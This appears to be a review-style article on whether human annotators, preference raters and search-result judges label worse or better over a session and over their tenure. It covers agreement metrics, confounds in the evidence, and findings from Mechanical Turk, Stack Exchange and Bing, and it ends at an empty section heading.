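# How label quality changes with time on task among crowd annotators and preference raters

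## What is measured when labels are said to get worse over a session

Many AI systems learn from examples labelled by hand, and people also judge how well the finished systems work. An annotator is anyone paid or recruited to assign such labels, such as what an image shows, whether a message is hateful, or how well a web page answers a search. A crowdworker is an annotator who takes the work through an online platform. A preference rater picks the better of two AI outputs, and developers use those choices to train language models. Most of this work is repetitive. One person may do hundreds of items in a row, and their labels may change as they go.

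Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied, for example, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw an image with a box around one region and a phrase such as "the zebras have stripes", and were asked whether the phrase was true of that region. Each task had 58 of these yes/no questions in random order, took about four minutes and paid roughly $6 an hour. The researchers already knew the answers to three of the 58 questions, one of which paired the phrase "a very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Workers could do more than one task, and the average worker answered 576 questions.

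If a worker's answers are worse at the end than at the beginning, the end could be the last question of a four-minute task, the last task of the day, or the last task of the month.

### Session, batch, position and tenure

A session is a stretch of work by one annotator without a long break. Researchers have to choose how long a break ends it. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) set the limit at one hour in *The Crowd is Made of People*, a study of the judges who score search results for Microsoft's Bing. They found that limits from 30 minutes to several hours made little difference to their conclusions.

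A batch is a fixed set of items that an annotator receives together. Some batches take minutes, like the 58 questions about images. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gave each annotator up to 50 tweets to label for hate speech. Other batches last for weeks. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 25 people 30 dialogues to label over one week and another 174 or 175 over the next two. A batch that large contains many sessions, with nights of sleep between them, so a change between its first and last items may not have happened within a single session.

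Position is how much an annotator has already done in the session or batch, measured in items or time. The unit matters because one item can require more than one decision. Some of the annotators in the hate-speech study answered two questions about each tweet on separate screens, so 50 tweets meant up to 100 screens. In the version that alternated the two questions, annotators made their eightieth decision on the fortieth tweet.

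Tenure is the whole period over which a person works on a task, across all sessions. Hata and colleagues call it a worker's lifetime and express it in percent, so the halfway point is the hundredth task for someone who did 200 and the two-hundredth for someone who did 400. Label quality can fall within every session yet stay flat over tenure. For example, a worker might start each evening at 92% accuracy, end it at 88%, and be back at 92% the next day. This worker's weekly average would stay at 90% throughout a three-month job. The reverse can also happen, if someone's accuracy holds steady within every session but falls slightly from month to month because they care less. Evidence about one of these time scales therefore doesn't show what happens on the others, and a preference rater who compares long chatbot answers for three hours a day could show either pattern, or both.

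### Accuracy, agreement and attention checks

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a label is a measurement like any other. Repeating it can give a different result, or the same wrong result every time. Each commonly used metric captures some of these errors.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference answer. The most reliable reference answers come from gold items, which have known answers and which the organiser mixes in among the rest. Gold items usually take expert time to create, so most jobs have few of them, and two people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that an unrepresentative set will systematically miss errors. Where there are no gold items, researchers often use the majority vote of several annotators, called a silver label, as the reference answer. Much of what the literature reports as accuracy is therefore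 agreement with other annotators.

Agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label. It needs no reference answer, but some of it is luck: two people who toss coins over a yes/no question will agree half the time. A kappa statistic takes the luck out. The simplest version, free-marginal kappa, assumes that people who guessed would use all k labels equally often and would therefore agree on 1/k of the items. With P for the observed share of agreement,

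κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than guessing would produce. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, reports this statistic, under the name Brennan–Prediger kappa, beside the raw figure: its reviewers agreed on 68.1% of codings on average, with a mean kappa of 0.524.

If annotators make their errors independently, their accuracy determines how often they agree. Two people on a yes/no task agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, and kappa is 0.64. If both drop to 85% accuracy, agreement falls to 74.5% and kappa to 0.49.

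| Accuracy of each annotator | Raw agreement | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |

A five-point loss in accuracy thus appears as a 7.5-point drop in agreement, or a drop of 0.15 in kappa. The declines reported in two studies of identical annotators could look quite different, depending on which measure the researchers used.

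When annotators make the same mistakes, their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of yes/no items correctly and make errors independently, so they agree on 82% of items. Late in the session, both stop reading the same tenth of the items, say the longest ones, and answer "yes" to each, which is correct for half of them. If they label the rest as before, each annotator's accuracy falls to 86%, but their agreement rises to 83.8% because they give the same answer to every item they don't read.

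The way kappa defines chance agreement also matters a good deal for changes over time. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* explains that the various kappas define chance differently and can lead to different conclusions about the same raters. Cohen's kappa, the best known, estimates chance from how often each person used each label, while free-marginal kappa assumes that all labels are used equally often. If two annotators agree on 82% of items and each says "yes" half the time, both statistics are 0.64. If both annotators later say "yes" to 80% of items but still agree on 82%, chance agreement under Cohen's definition rises from 50% to 68% and Cohen's kappa falls to 0.44, while free-marginal kappa stays at 0.64. However, free-marginal kappa understates chance agreement when annotators hardly ever use some of the labels, as *Inter-Coder Agreement for Nominal Scales* (2012) points out.

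An attention check is a question that anyone reading carefully would pass. The sailboat question is one, and it is also a gold item because the researchers knew its answer. Pass rates are attractive because checks are easy to write, and some experimenters put the same check early for some people and late for others. But a pass rate only measures whether people are reading. A tired worker can notice that there is no sailboat in the picture and still misjudge a phrase that is nearly right, so label quality can decline on harder items while the pass rate stays steady. The pass rate is also imprecise for any one person. Hata and colleagues rated each worker on the last 30 checks, and with a true pass rate of 95%, chance alone typically moves such a score by about four percentage points in either direction.

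Another measure is the hidden repeat, an item shown to the same annotator again without notice. It tests whether people are consistent with themselves, which *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls stability and distinguishes from accuracy and from reproducibility, which is whether different people agree. Repeats cost money and add no labels for new items. That may be why Abercrombie and colleagues, in a count cited by Harvey and colleagues, found such a test in just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. Hidden repeats are probably the most useful measure for preference raters, because whether a rater makes the same choice twice is meaningful even when raters' tastes differ. Agreement between raters is not necessarily meaningful there, as Harvey and colleagues note, since people may prefer different answers when both are good.

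### Drift and decline

Drift is any systematic change in labels with position. Decline is drift that makes the labels less accurate or less consistent. A judge who scores web pages from 0 to 100 might, by the third hour, give every page three points more than in the first. This drift is not necessarily decline. The judge is as consistent as before, still putting the pages in the same order and giving the same score to a page seen twice within the third hour. Accuracy could rise or fall, since a judge who began too strict gets closer to the right scores by growing lenient. The drift can still do damage, because a firm that had its old search engine scored in the first hour and its new one in the third would see an improvement that does not exist.

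Thomas and colleagues found that the Bing judges' scores gradually rose over a session and that consecutive scores grew more alike. The second finding is harder to attribute to leniency, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them, unless many scores hit the top of the scale.

Researchers who study exam marking long ago separated changes in accuracy from changes in how markers use the scale. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, examined the marking of a national English literature exam for American school students. Some markers became more or less accurate as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the points of the scale. In an earlier simulation, *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) tested statistical methods for detecting such changes. The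 methods were good at identifying raters who moved toward the middle of the scale or spread out to its ends, particularly when the shift was moderate or large. They detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when the effects were very large, so a null result in ratings without known answers is weak evidence that nobody got tired.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked whether readers find a certain turn of phrase in scientific papers annoying. Two of the researchers labelled about 1,000 uses of it in shuffled order. For one annotator, the share of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. For the other, it rose from 5% in the first fifth to 9% in the last, a trend that could still be chance. The rise came from a jump between two batches that this annotator had labelled on different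 days. A plot of labels against position would have shown a slope, even though the rate was flat within each batch.

They add that because the order was random, such a shift raises the level for all groups of items alike and does less harm to comparisons between groups. Pairwise preference ratings are similarly protected, because a rater who grows lenient does so towards both outputs, and the leniency cancels. Drift in preference ratings would have to take some other form, such as a growing habit of choosing the left-hand answer, choosing the longer one, or calling everything a tie.

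### Why quality might fall, and why it might rise

Declining label quality is usually blamed on fatigue. Four of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed about annotation projects mentioned it as a source of honest mistakes. Boredom differs from fatigue in that the annotator could still do the work well but no longer wants to. Satisficing, a term Kern and colleagues take from survey research, means saving effort by choosing an answer that is good enough to be accepted instead of weighing the alternatives. People can satisfice from the first item, which makes their labels poor throughout rather than worse over time, so only satisficing that increases over the session is relevant here.

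Annotators also learn as they work. By item 50 they have applied the instructions to a few dozen cases and settled on where to draw the line between two labels. Markiewicz and colleagues tested this directly by having annotators label 30 dialogues, in which one person tries to influence another, before the main work and again after it. The second time, annotators were faster (an average of 5.86 minutes per text, down from 6.56) and more confident in their answers. A language model given 30 of the second-round labellings as examples matched the labels of the main set slightly better than one given first-round labellings, with an overlap score of 0.536 against 0.521. Agreement between annotators barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327, and they found the work more demanding, with the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rising from 50.8 to 60.6.

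This is decent evidence that quality can rise, though not that practice alone raised it. The organisers held a session to answer questions after the first round, and by the end everyone had seen the 30 texts before. The process also took about a month, so it provides little evidence about how quality changes over a single afternoon of work.

Response times can't distinguish practice from reduced effort without a second measurement, because both explanations predict that people get faster. Hata and colleagues found that the time per yes/no question fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 over workers' tenure, and they attributed this to practice because accuracy held up. Thomas and colleagues found that the time per label fell over a session. Because scores were converging at the same time, they concluded that the judges were doing less mental work for each label.

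Learning and fatigue may also overlap within one short batch. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) treats each person's first 25 tweets as an early phase, in which labelling times drop, and the next 25 as a late phase. It discards everything after the fiftieth tweet, partly because the data showed possible signs of fatigue. If accuracy rises early in a session and falls late, a straight line fitted to the whole session can be flat.

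### What can imitate or hide a decline

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a bit of notation that helps here. They write the error in a label as a sum of three terms,

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is the lasting tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is whatever varies from one occasion to the next for the same person, such as tiredness or distraction. A claim that people get worse over a session is a claim about σ. But anyone who plots average accuracy against position averages over the items that happened to come up at that point and over the people who were still working, so changes in β and ρ get into the curve as well.

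The average accuracy of the workers who remain in a session can rise even as every worker gets worse, if the less accurate workers leave. For example, if half of a group are 95% accurate and half are 85%, the average is 90%. If everyone then loses three points and the weaker half leaves, the remaining workers average 92%. In the condition where Hata and colleagues showed workers their rating and rejected work below a 96% standard, 200 of 267 workers stopped once their rating fell below that standard. The average can also overstate the decline, if the careful workers are the first to find better-paid work.

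Reviewers who join partway through have the same effect as those who leave. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed human reviewers who scored recordings of an AI job interviewer for five months. During that time a stricter reviewer joined, whose scores were 0.79 standard deviations below a colleague's on the same batches. In the raw averages, the interviewer seemed to improve by only 0.002 standard deviations per month. After correcting for the reviewers' strictness, the improvement was 0.102 per month. Zhang and Esposito could make that correction because the two reviewers had overlapped. They acknowledge that overlap cannot reveal a drift in both reviewers' standards at once, because it looks the same as a change in what they are rating.

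Accuracy can also fall because the items get harder. If annotators get 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones right, and the share of hard items rises from 20% in the first half of the file to 40% in the second, accuracy drops from 90% to 85% with no change in the annotators. Sorting a file by date, topic or source can cause this unintentionally. The mix of items also affects measures that seem independent of difficulty. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) uses long runs of identical labels, one sign of an inattentive annotator, to look for fatigue without gold answers. With three labels in equal shares and random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If 60% of the items belong to one category and 20% to each of the others, a fully alert annotator produces runs averaging about 1.8. The mix can even change the judgments themselves. Earlier research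 had found that a category's share of a sample can shift how readily people apply it, so Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch.

Time of day is a subtler problem because it is part of σ, so comparing each person with themselves does not remove its effect. The Bing judges gave scores almost two points above average at 2 p.m. and much lower scores between 2 and 6 a.m., and the pattern persisted when Thomas and colleagues allowed each judge a separate baseline. A judge who works from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. will show falling scores over the session, but part of that fall would also occur in someone who had just got up.

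Last, the reference answer may change. When three people vote on an item and each earns a point for siding with the majority, each person's own vote helps decide what counts as correct. If all three are right 90% of the time, independently, each sides with the majority on 91% of the items. If all slip to 85%, each sides with the majority on 87.25%, so a five-point loss in accuracy is measured as a loss of 3.75 points. If they all become more lenient together, the majority shifts with them and measured accuracy may not fall at all. Hata and colleagues took two precautions against a bad reference. They had new workers vote again on 15,000 items six months later, and the verdict was the same for 99.3%. This rules out a noisy majority but would not expose an error that most voters share, so they also compared the majority with their own judgment on 1,000 items and found a match in 98.2%. Such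 a check is feasible for simple factual questions, such as whether zebras have stripes. For hate speech, Kern and colleagues declined to treat any set of labels as the truth, and a preference between two acceptable chatbot answers may have no correct answer to check against.

### A design that would isolate the effect

Most of these problems have known remedies, and a study could combine them. Each annotator would get the items in a new random order, so that difficulty is unrelated to position and the same item comes early for one person and late for another. Start times would vary, ideally at random, to separate the effect of time on task from that of time of day. Gold items would appear at a constant rate throughout the session, with answers that the researchers settled beforehand without using the annotators' votes. The analysis would compare each person's late labels with their early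 ones, which removes ρ.

Comparing only those who finished the session with their own earlier work correctly measures the change for them, from 95% to 92% in the example above, but it doesn't show how those who left would have done had they stayed. If people quit because they are tired, those who finish are the ones least affected by fatigue. A fixed session length, with payment that gives people little reason to leave early, protects better against this problem.

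Where hidden repeats are placed affects what they measure. A pair with one copy early in the session and one late picks up both drift and ordinary inconsistency. To find out whether consistency itself declines, the design also needs pairs close together near the start and pairs equally close together near the end. Zamaraeva and colleagues came close to the ideal for a small project. They hid repeats of 80 early items among later ones, and the two annotators kept their first label on 61 and 67 of them. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the first annotator's changes were evenly balanced between the two directions. But all the pairs ran from early to late, so we can't tell whether the first annotator's 76% consistency reflects a decline or is simply how often this person would have repeated a label ten minutes after giving it.

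The main expense is collecting enough gold answers. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%, a researcher needs nearly 700 gold answers from the start of sessions and as many from the end, if the answers are treated as independent. A three-point drop requires close to 1,800 at each end. A hundred annotators could supply that many by answering 18 gold items each in their first half-hour and 18 in their last, but five annotators would need a great many sessions.

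Gold items work poorly for preference rating because the only pairs with an undisputed answer are lopsided ones, where one reply is garbled or off topic, and these only check whether the rater is paying attention. Hidden repeats suit preference rating much better. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used repeats in a similar task, in which people rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale. Some pairs returned after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, and a few pairs consisted of the same response twice. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. In a preference task, reversing the pair should reverse the side chosen, so a rater who has fallen into the habit of clicking the left-hand reply will contradict the earlier answer every time.

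## Image labelling on Mechanical Turk over weeks and months

Visual Genome is a collection of about 108,000 photographs that Mechanical Turk workers described in detail to help train computer vision systems. Some of those workers stayed for months. Hata and colleagues used about nine million of the workers' annotations to test whether the quality of their work fell the longer they stayed.

The annotations came from three tasks. In the description task, a worker marked parts of a photograph and wrote five to ten short phrases about them. In the question task, a worker wrote seven questions and their answers about each of two photographs. In the verification task, a worker judged whether each of 50 such question-answer pairs was relevant and correct. Each task took three or four minutes.

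A small group did most of the work. The top 1% of describers averaged 5,455 tasks each, or about 45 eight-hour days. Hata and colleagues analysed only workers who had done at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours. These workers produced 94.5% of the descriptions, 70.5% of the question-answer pairs and 66.3% of the verification votes, so the results cover most of the dataset but only a minority of the people who tried the work.

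### Accuracy at the start and end of a worker's tenure

A description or question-answer pair counted as correct if at least two of three other workers accepted it. A verification vote counted as correct if it matched the majority.

| Task | Workers | Workers with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Errors per 1,000, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 21 to 34 |
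| Questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 116 to 125 |
| Verification | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 119 to 110 |

Hata and colleagues conclude that workers are extremely stable, which is true of their accuracy. The error rates are less reassuring for descriptions, where the share of wrong ones rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%. The error rate rose by about 8% for questions and answers and fell by about 8% for verification.

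They also call the drop in accuracy insignificant, which is doubtful in the statistical sense. Describers' accuracy changed by an average of 3.3 points, up or down, with a standard deviation of 5.6. With 657 workers, the standard error of the average change is about 0.25 points, so a fall of 1.3 points is about five times the standard error. The fall is small but probably real. It also combines workers who improved with workers who got worse. To produce a net fall of 1.3 points when the average change in either direction was 3.3, losses must have averaged 2.3 points and gains 1.0 across all workers.

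The extra errors did little harm to the dataset. *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper that introduced the collection, explains that the project added a description only if at least two of the three checkers accepted it. The later descriptions cost more per usable item because the project rejected more of them. In a project that accepts the first label it receives, the errors would have stayed in the dataset.

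### More repetition and more speed

Because an accurate description can still be lazy, Hata and colleagues also measured the share of bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) that were unique across two consecutive tasks. For descriptions, this share fell from 82.4% at the start of a worker's tenure to 78.4% at the end, and for questions it fell from 60.7% to 54.0%. The drop for descriptions amounts to fewer than two bigrams in a typical task of about 42.

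The measured fall understates how much workers would have repeated themselves without a filter. The software rejected any description that overlapped too much with an earlier one of the same photograph, or with the 100 most common descriptions in the whole dataset, so workers could not keep submitting phrases like "sky is blue".

The average also hides a few workers whose phrases became so generic that they fitted almost any picture. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of describers and 2% of question writers as satisficing. They flagged anyone at least as far below the average for variety as the most varied writer was above it. This threshold is rather arbitrary, since one exceptionally inventive worker would lower it and leave fewer people flagged. It also uses each person's average over their whole tenure, so it can flag someone who was formulaic from the first day and miss someone who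 became so near the end. Checkers accepted the generic phrases because they were true, so the accuracy figures don't reflect this problem.

Verification got about 25% faster over a worker's tenure. The researchers had no timings for the two writing tasks.

Annotators don't always become repetitive in long jobs. When the annotators studied by Markiewicz and colleagues returned to their first 30 dialogues, the psychologists and communication experts among them listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences of giving in to someone's influence, up from 2.28. The average for the adolescents, parents and teachers hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. This comparison is cleaner than the Mechanical Turk one in one respect, because the annotators saw the same items both times, while Visual Genome workers saw different photographs at the beginning and end. But some of the gain could come from familiarity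 with the dialogues.

### Do workers aim for the minimum?

Workers' accuracy may stay steady because they have a natural level that they keep to, or because they have worked out what the requester will accept and do just enough to meet it. Hata and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,134 workers, using the yes/no task with the zebras and the sailboat. Some workers faced a strict threshold of 96% on the attention checks, and others a lenient one of 70%. The strict threshold was slightly above the median worker's score in a pilot, which was 95.5%. Within each group, half could see their score and how it changed after each task, while the rest learned only whether the researchers had accepted their work.

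Workers who could see that 70% was enough still scored well above it, which suggests they were not aiming for the minimum. Across 34,998 attention checks, the lenient groups averaged 93.6% with the score visible and 93.3% with it hidden, compared with 95.2% and 94.2% in the strict groups. Neither the threshold (p = 0.45) nor its visibility (p = 0.13) had a significant effect.

The threshold did change who stayed. The strict group with visible scores lost 200 of its 267 workers after they fell below the standard. In the lenient group with visible scores, almost everyone continued even after falling below 70%, and many climbed back above 96%. Hata and colleagues infer that people choose to leave tasks that are too hard for them. But some of those who left were probably unlucky. The strict rule allowed one mistake in the last 30 checks, and a worker who passes 95% of checks in the long run will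 make two or more mistakes in 45% of 30-check stretches.

The significance tests covered only workers who had done more than five tasks, and the strict visible group had already lost people by then. Those losses should have raised the group's average, so the threshold's effect on individual effort was, if anything, smaller than the raw difference of one or two points. This strengthens the case against the idea that workers calculate the minimum effort they need to make. However, the 1,134 workers averaged only about ten tasks each, or 40 minutes of work, so the experiment can't explain why people remain steady over months. The checks were also too easy to show whether workers took less care over difficult questions.

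Workers did respond to feedback in a task where extra effort finds more. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers draw a box around every face in photographs with up to 14 faces. Accuracy dropped as the number of faces grew. Neither paying more for crowded pictures nor giving bonuses after the task helped. Accuracy improved when workers were given gold items that showed how accurate they had been, and improved further when warnings and bonuses were tied to those items. The best version raised accuracy by 7.5% over the baseline. Since money alone didn't help, part of the gain may have come from workers learning what a good box looks like, which the bare score in the threshold experiment couldn't teach them.

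### Predicting late work from early work

If each person's accuracy stays steady, early work should predict late work. For question writers with at least 200 tasks, Hata and colleagues used accuracy on the first five tasks to predict accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 points when predicting the overall average of 87.8% for everyone.

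This is useful for a requester who wants to pick good workers after 20 minutes, but it's weaker evidence that individuals don't change. When the researchers averaged the first 200 tasks instead of the first five, the error fell only to 3.0 points. If workers never changed and their mistakes were independent, chance would produce an average error of only about 1.6 points, because each worker would have written about 2,800 question-answer pairs in those 200 tasks and at least 280 more in the last tenth. The remaining error suggests that many question writers got somewhat better or worse, and that these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

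### Does this rule out fatigue?

Hata and colleagues say that workers "do not appear to suffer from long-term fatigue effects". That is a fair reading for fatigue that builds up over weeks, apart from the small rise in description errors. But their analysis can hardly detect fatigue within an evening, because they measured position as a percentage of each worker's tenure. The median description writer did 349 tasks, or about 23 hours of work. A tenth of that is more than two hours, which could be a whole session, so each part of the curve mixes fresh work with tired work. The data can be downloaded, according to their project page, so someone could divide it into sessions if it includes submission times.

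The workers could also stop whenever they liked, which may partly explain why quality held steady. Hata and colleagues suggest that people may have taken a break or left when they felt tired. They contrast this with United States Air Force research in which airmen's performance deteriorated over long compulsory shifts. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* reports a Mechanical Turk experiment in which short diversions between tasks kept more workers going when batches took hours, which supports the idea that tired or bored workers leave.

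The reference answer was the majority's verdict, and the researchers disagreed with it on 1.8% of the items they checked themselves. That is close to the 2.1% of descriptions counted as wrong at the start, so many of those early errors may have been mistakes by the checkers. The rise of 1.3 points is more trustworthy than the ratio between the two error rates, which could be much larger than it looks if the checkers' mistakes were constant. For verification, the reference answer included the worker's own vote. The small improvement in verification might also be partly due to the material, because the questions were becoming more alike and perhaps easier to judge.

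### Falling within sessions, rising over years

*Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production* (Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2017) measured change on both time scales among unpaid volunteers. It analysed answers written between 2008 and 2014 on Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people answer each other's questions, many of them about programming. The person who asked can accept one answer as the best. The study left out questions with only one answer, since the asker could accept that answer for lack of alternatives.

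A session was defined as ending after a break of 100 minutes. The gaps between a person's answers tended to be either 10 to 20 minutes or at least most of a day, with few in between, so other cutoffs gave much the same results. Almost three quarters of sessions contained only one answer.

Quality fell within sessions. When people wrote four answers in a row, askers accepted about 36% of the first answers and less than 33.5% of the last. Across sessions of different lengths, the last answer was about 20% shorter than the first and had around 10% fewer lines of code and links.

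These comparisons are all between sessions of the same length. When Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) pooled the same data across all session lengths in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, they found the opposite, that later answers were more likely to be accepted. This is because only people who write long runs of answers reach the later positions, and their answers do better from the start.

Ferrara and colleagues also tested whether the decline depended on where sessions began and ended. They kept each person's answers in order but shuffled the gaps between them, so that sessions began and ended in arbitrary places, and the decline disappeared. The test came from *Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (Singer, Ferrara and colleagues, 2016), which studied Reddit comments and counted a gap of more than 60 minutes as the end of a session. Those comments also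 got shorter and drew fewer replies as a session went on. Singer and colleagues gave each user a separate baseline and allowed for session length, and still found about 2% less text and 6% fewer replies with each further comment.

Shuffling the gaps doesn't show that people were tired. Stack Exchange users choose what to answer, and may start a session with the question they know most about and end with one they only half understand. An annotator who gets images in random order has no such choice. People may also decide when to stop based on how well they are doing. Agarwal, Burghardt and Lerman (2017), in *On Quitting*, found that players of an online game tended to end a session right after an unusually high score, which made their skill appear to jump in the last game. On Stack Exchange, quality could instead appear to drop at the end if people who are about to leave write a short, hurried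 answer.

Answer quality rises with tenure, even though it falls within a session. Ferrara and colleagues sorted all answers by how long the writer had been active, and the acceptance rate rose from about 25% in the tenth with the newest writers to 40% in the tenth with the most experienced. Experienced writers' answers declined within a session about as much as novices' did, but from a higher level, so their last answer of a session was typically better than a novice's first.

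Some of that rise occurs because people whose answers do badly tend to drop out, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge. Alipourfard and colleagues also found that among users with the same reputation, a score the site awards mainly for contributions others like, those who had written more answers were less likely to have the next one accepted. A user who needed ten times as many answers to earn the same reputation was probably less good all along, so this result doesn't mean that practice makes people worse. But it does show that the raw gain with experience is a poor measure of how much anyone learned. In a follow-up, *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data*, Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018) found that the decline within sessions was not universal, since users with the highest reputations seemed to do better later in a session.

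In the Stack Exchange data, there was a drop of two or three points within a session and a difference of 15 points between new and experienced users, so a graph of tenure alone would have shown only the improvement. The Mechanical Turk labelling data could contain a similar drop, but it may not, because the two settings differ. Writing an answer for strangers takes more thought than deciding whether a phrase fits a picture, and Stack Exchange's volunteers had no pay to lose by getting careless.

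### What carries over to preference rating

Hata and colleagues caution that their results cover short labelling tasks and may not extend to more complex work. Preference rating tasks vary in complexity. Picking the better of two one-line replies resembles their verification task, and a rater who does it for months may well stay as steady as their workers did. Comparing two long answers is more like searching a crowded photograph for faces, because a rater who reads further can find another mistake, and the label doesn't show whether the rater stopped early. Raters who click faster also write no text that could reveal a habit, as repeated phrases did for the workers who described images.

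Working conditions also differ. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that some labelling firms pay a fixed hourly rate and may set productivity quotas, as call centres do. A preference rater at such a firm can't stop working whenever their attention fades, so data from workers who could leave at any time are a poor guide to the quality of that rater's labels in the fourth hour of a shift.

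## Search-result judges at Microsoft Bing over a session

The judges who score search results for Bing were paid by the hour, as some preference raters are. Microsoft uses their scores to decide whether a new version of Bing is better than the current one. A judge sees a query and a web page, considers qualities like topic, authority and freshness, and picks one of five labels: bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. Thomas and colleagues analysed several hundred thousand labels from around the world, converting them to a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 25.

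Within a session, each judge saw queries and pages in random order, at least among those available at the time, so later pages should have been no better than earlier ones. The researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each judge a separate baseline. This was essential because judges' baselines varied widely, from 7 to 79 points, with the middle half spanning 13 points. Without separate baselines, a few lenient judges who worked long sessions could have made scores appear to rise.

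Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour or, in a second model, by 0.013 points per label. Neighbouring grades are 25 points apart, so the hourly rise is equivalent to about one page in 23 being rated one grade higher after an hour. With each label, the difference between consecutive scores shrank by 0.016 points and the time taken fell by 0.16 seconds.

These estimates are straight-line averages, and the one for time can't describe a long session well. The two slopes for scores imply a pace of about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds. If a judge averaged 43 seconds over 300 labels and did each label 0.16 seconds faster than the one before, the first would take 67 seconds and the last 19. Judges more likely speed up mainly at the beginning and then level off. The rise in scores may level off too.

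### A four-point drift against a difference of a few points

If the slope holds, a judge's scores rise by 3.9 points over 300 labels, or about three and a half hours of work at the implied pace. Competing versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so the drift can be as large as the improvement that Microsoft wants to detect.

In April 2021, the daily score for one part of Bing's search dropped by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, when it usually moved by about 0.1. The drop came mostly from judges in a few countries, many of which had large populations observing a religious festival that had just begun. Scores returned to normal when Microsoft collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues think the judges may have been tired or hungry, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

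A drift of four points can distort a comparison between two versions of a search engine, depending on the order in which judges label the pages. If pages from both versions are mixed at random, the drift raises both averages equally. But if the old version's pages fill the first half of a 300-label session and the new version's fill the second, the drift alone gives the new version an advantage of about two points. A similar bias can arise by accident if a company scores its existing engine first and later sends out only the pages that nobody has labelled yet. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the work for all versions at the same time, having judges score some pages again in later batches, and perhaps capping the number of labels per session. They estimate that a cap of 100 would limit the rise to 1.3 points.

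Even with random order, the measured difference between the two versions shrinks if judges start giving some pages a label that doesn't depend on the page. If they do this for one page in ten, a true difference of three points is measured as 2.7.

The same drift could affect comparisons between people and machines. Thomas, in *Using Language Models for Relevance Labelling*, reports that Bing has since used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to label search results under human oversight. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) found that human assessors were stricter than an automatic labeller called UMBRELA. If people grow more lenient as they work, the size of such a gap depends partly on how long the assessors have been working.

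### Drift without a measure of accuracy

The Bing results show drift towards leniency. They don't show that the labels became less accurate, because the session analysis has no gold answers.

Microsoft had gold items on its labelling platform. In a separate analysis of more than 300 million small tasks of many kinds, Thomas and colleagues found that judges' accuracy on gold items was about 0.3% lower for each additional type of task they did in a day. They didn't say whether switching tasks causes errors or whether judges who are doing badly switch tasks. They also didn't report accuracy by position in the session, which would have shown whether the rise in scores reflected a decline in quality.

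Another test is whether assessors give a repeated item the same label. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) searched the judgments from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, for near-identical documents that assessors had unknowingly judged twice for the same query. Where at least one copy had been called relevant, assessors gave the two copies different labels in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the collection and the number of labels.

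In all five collections, copies of a document were further apart on average when their labels differed than when they matched, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. In one collection, an average of 133 documents separated copies with different labels, compared with 32 for copies with the same label. This pattern suggests that assessors forget their criteria or gradually change them. It doesn't show that late judgments are worse than early ones, since both copies count equally towards an inconsistency. The records also don't include breaks, so some pairs may span several sessions.

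Scholer and colleagues also ranked search engines using only the early judgments and then only the late ones. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.40 and 0.70, while rankings based on different people's judgments usually correlate at about 0.9. But TREC assessors don't see documents in random order. In the older collections, the documents were sorted by news source, so the early and late halves contained different material. Bing's random order avoids this problem, but hidden repeats in a randomised session would be better evidence than either study provides.

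### Less effort or more practice?

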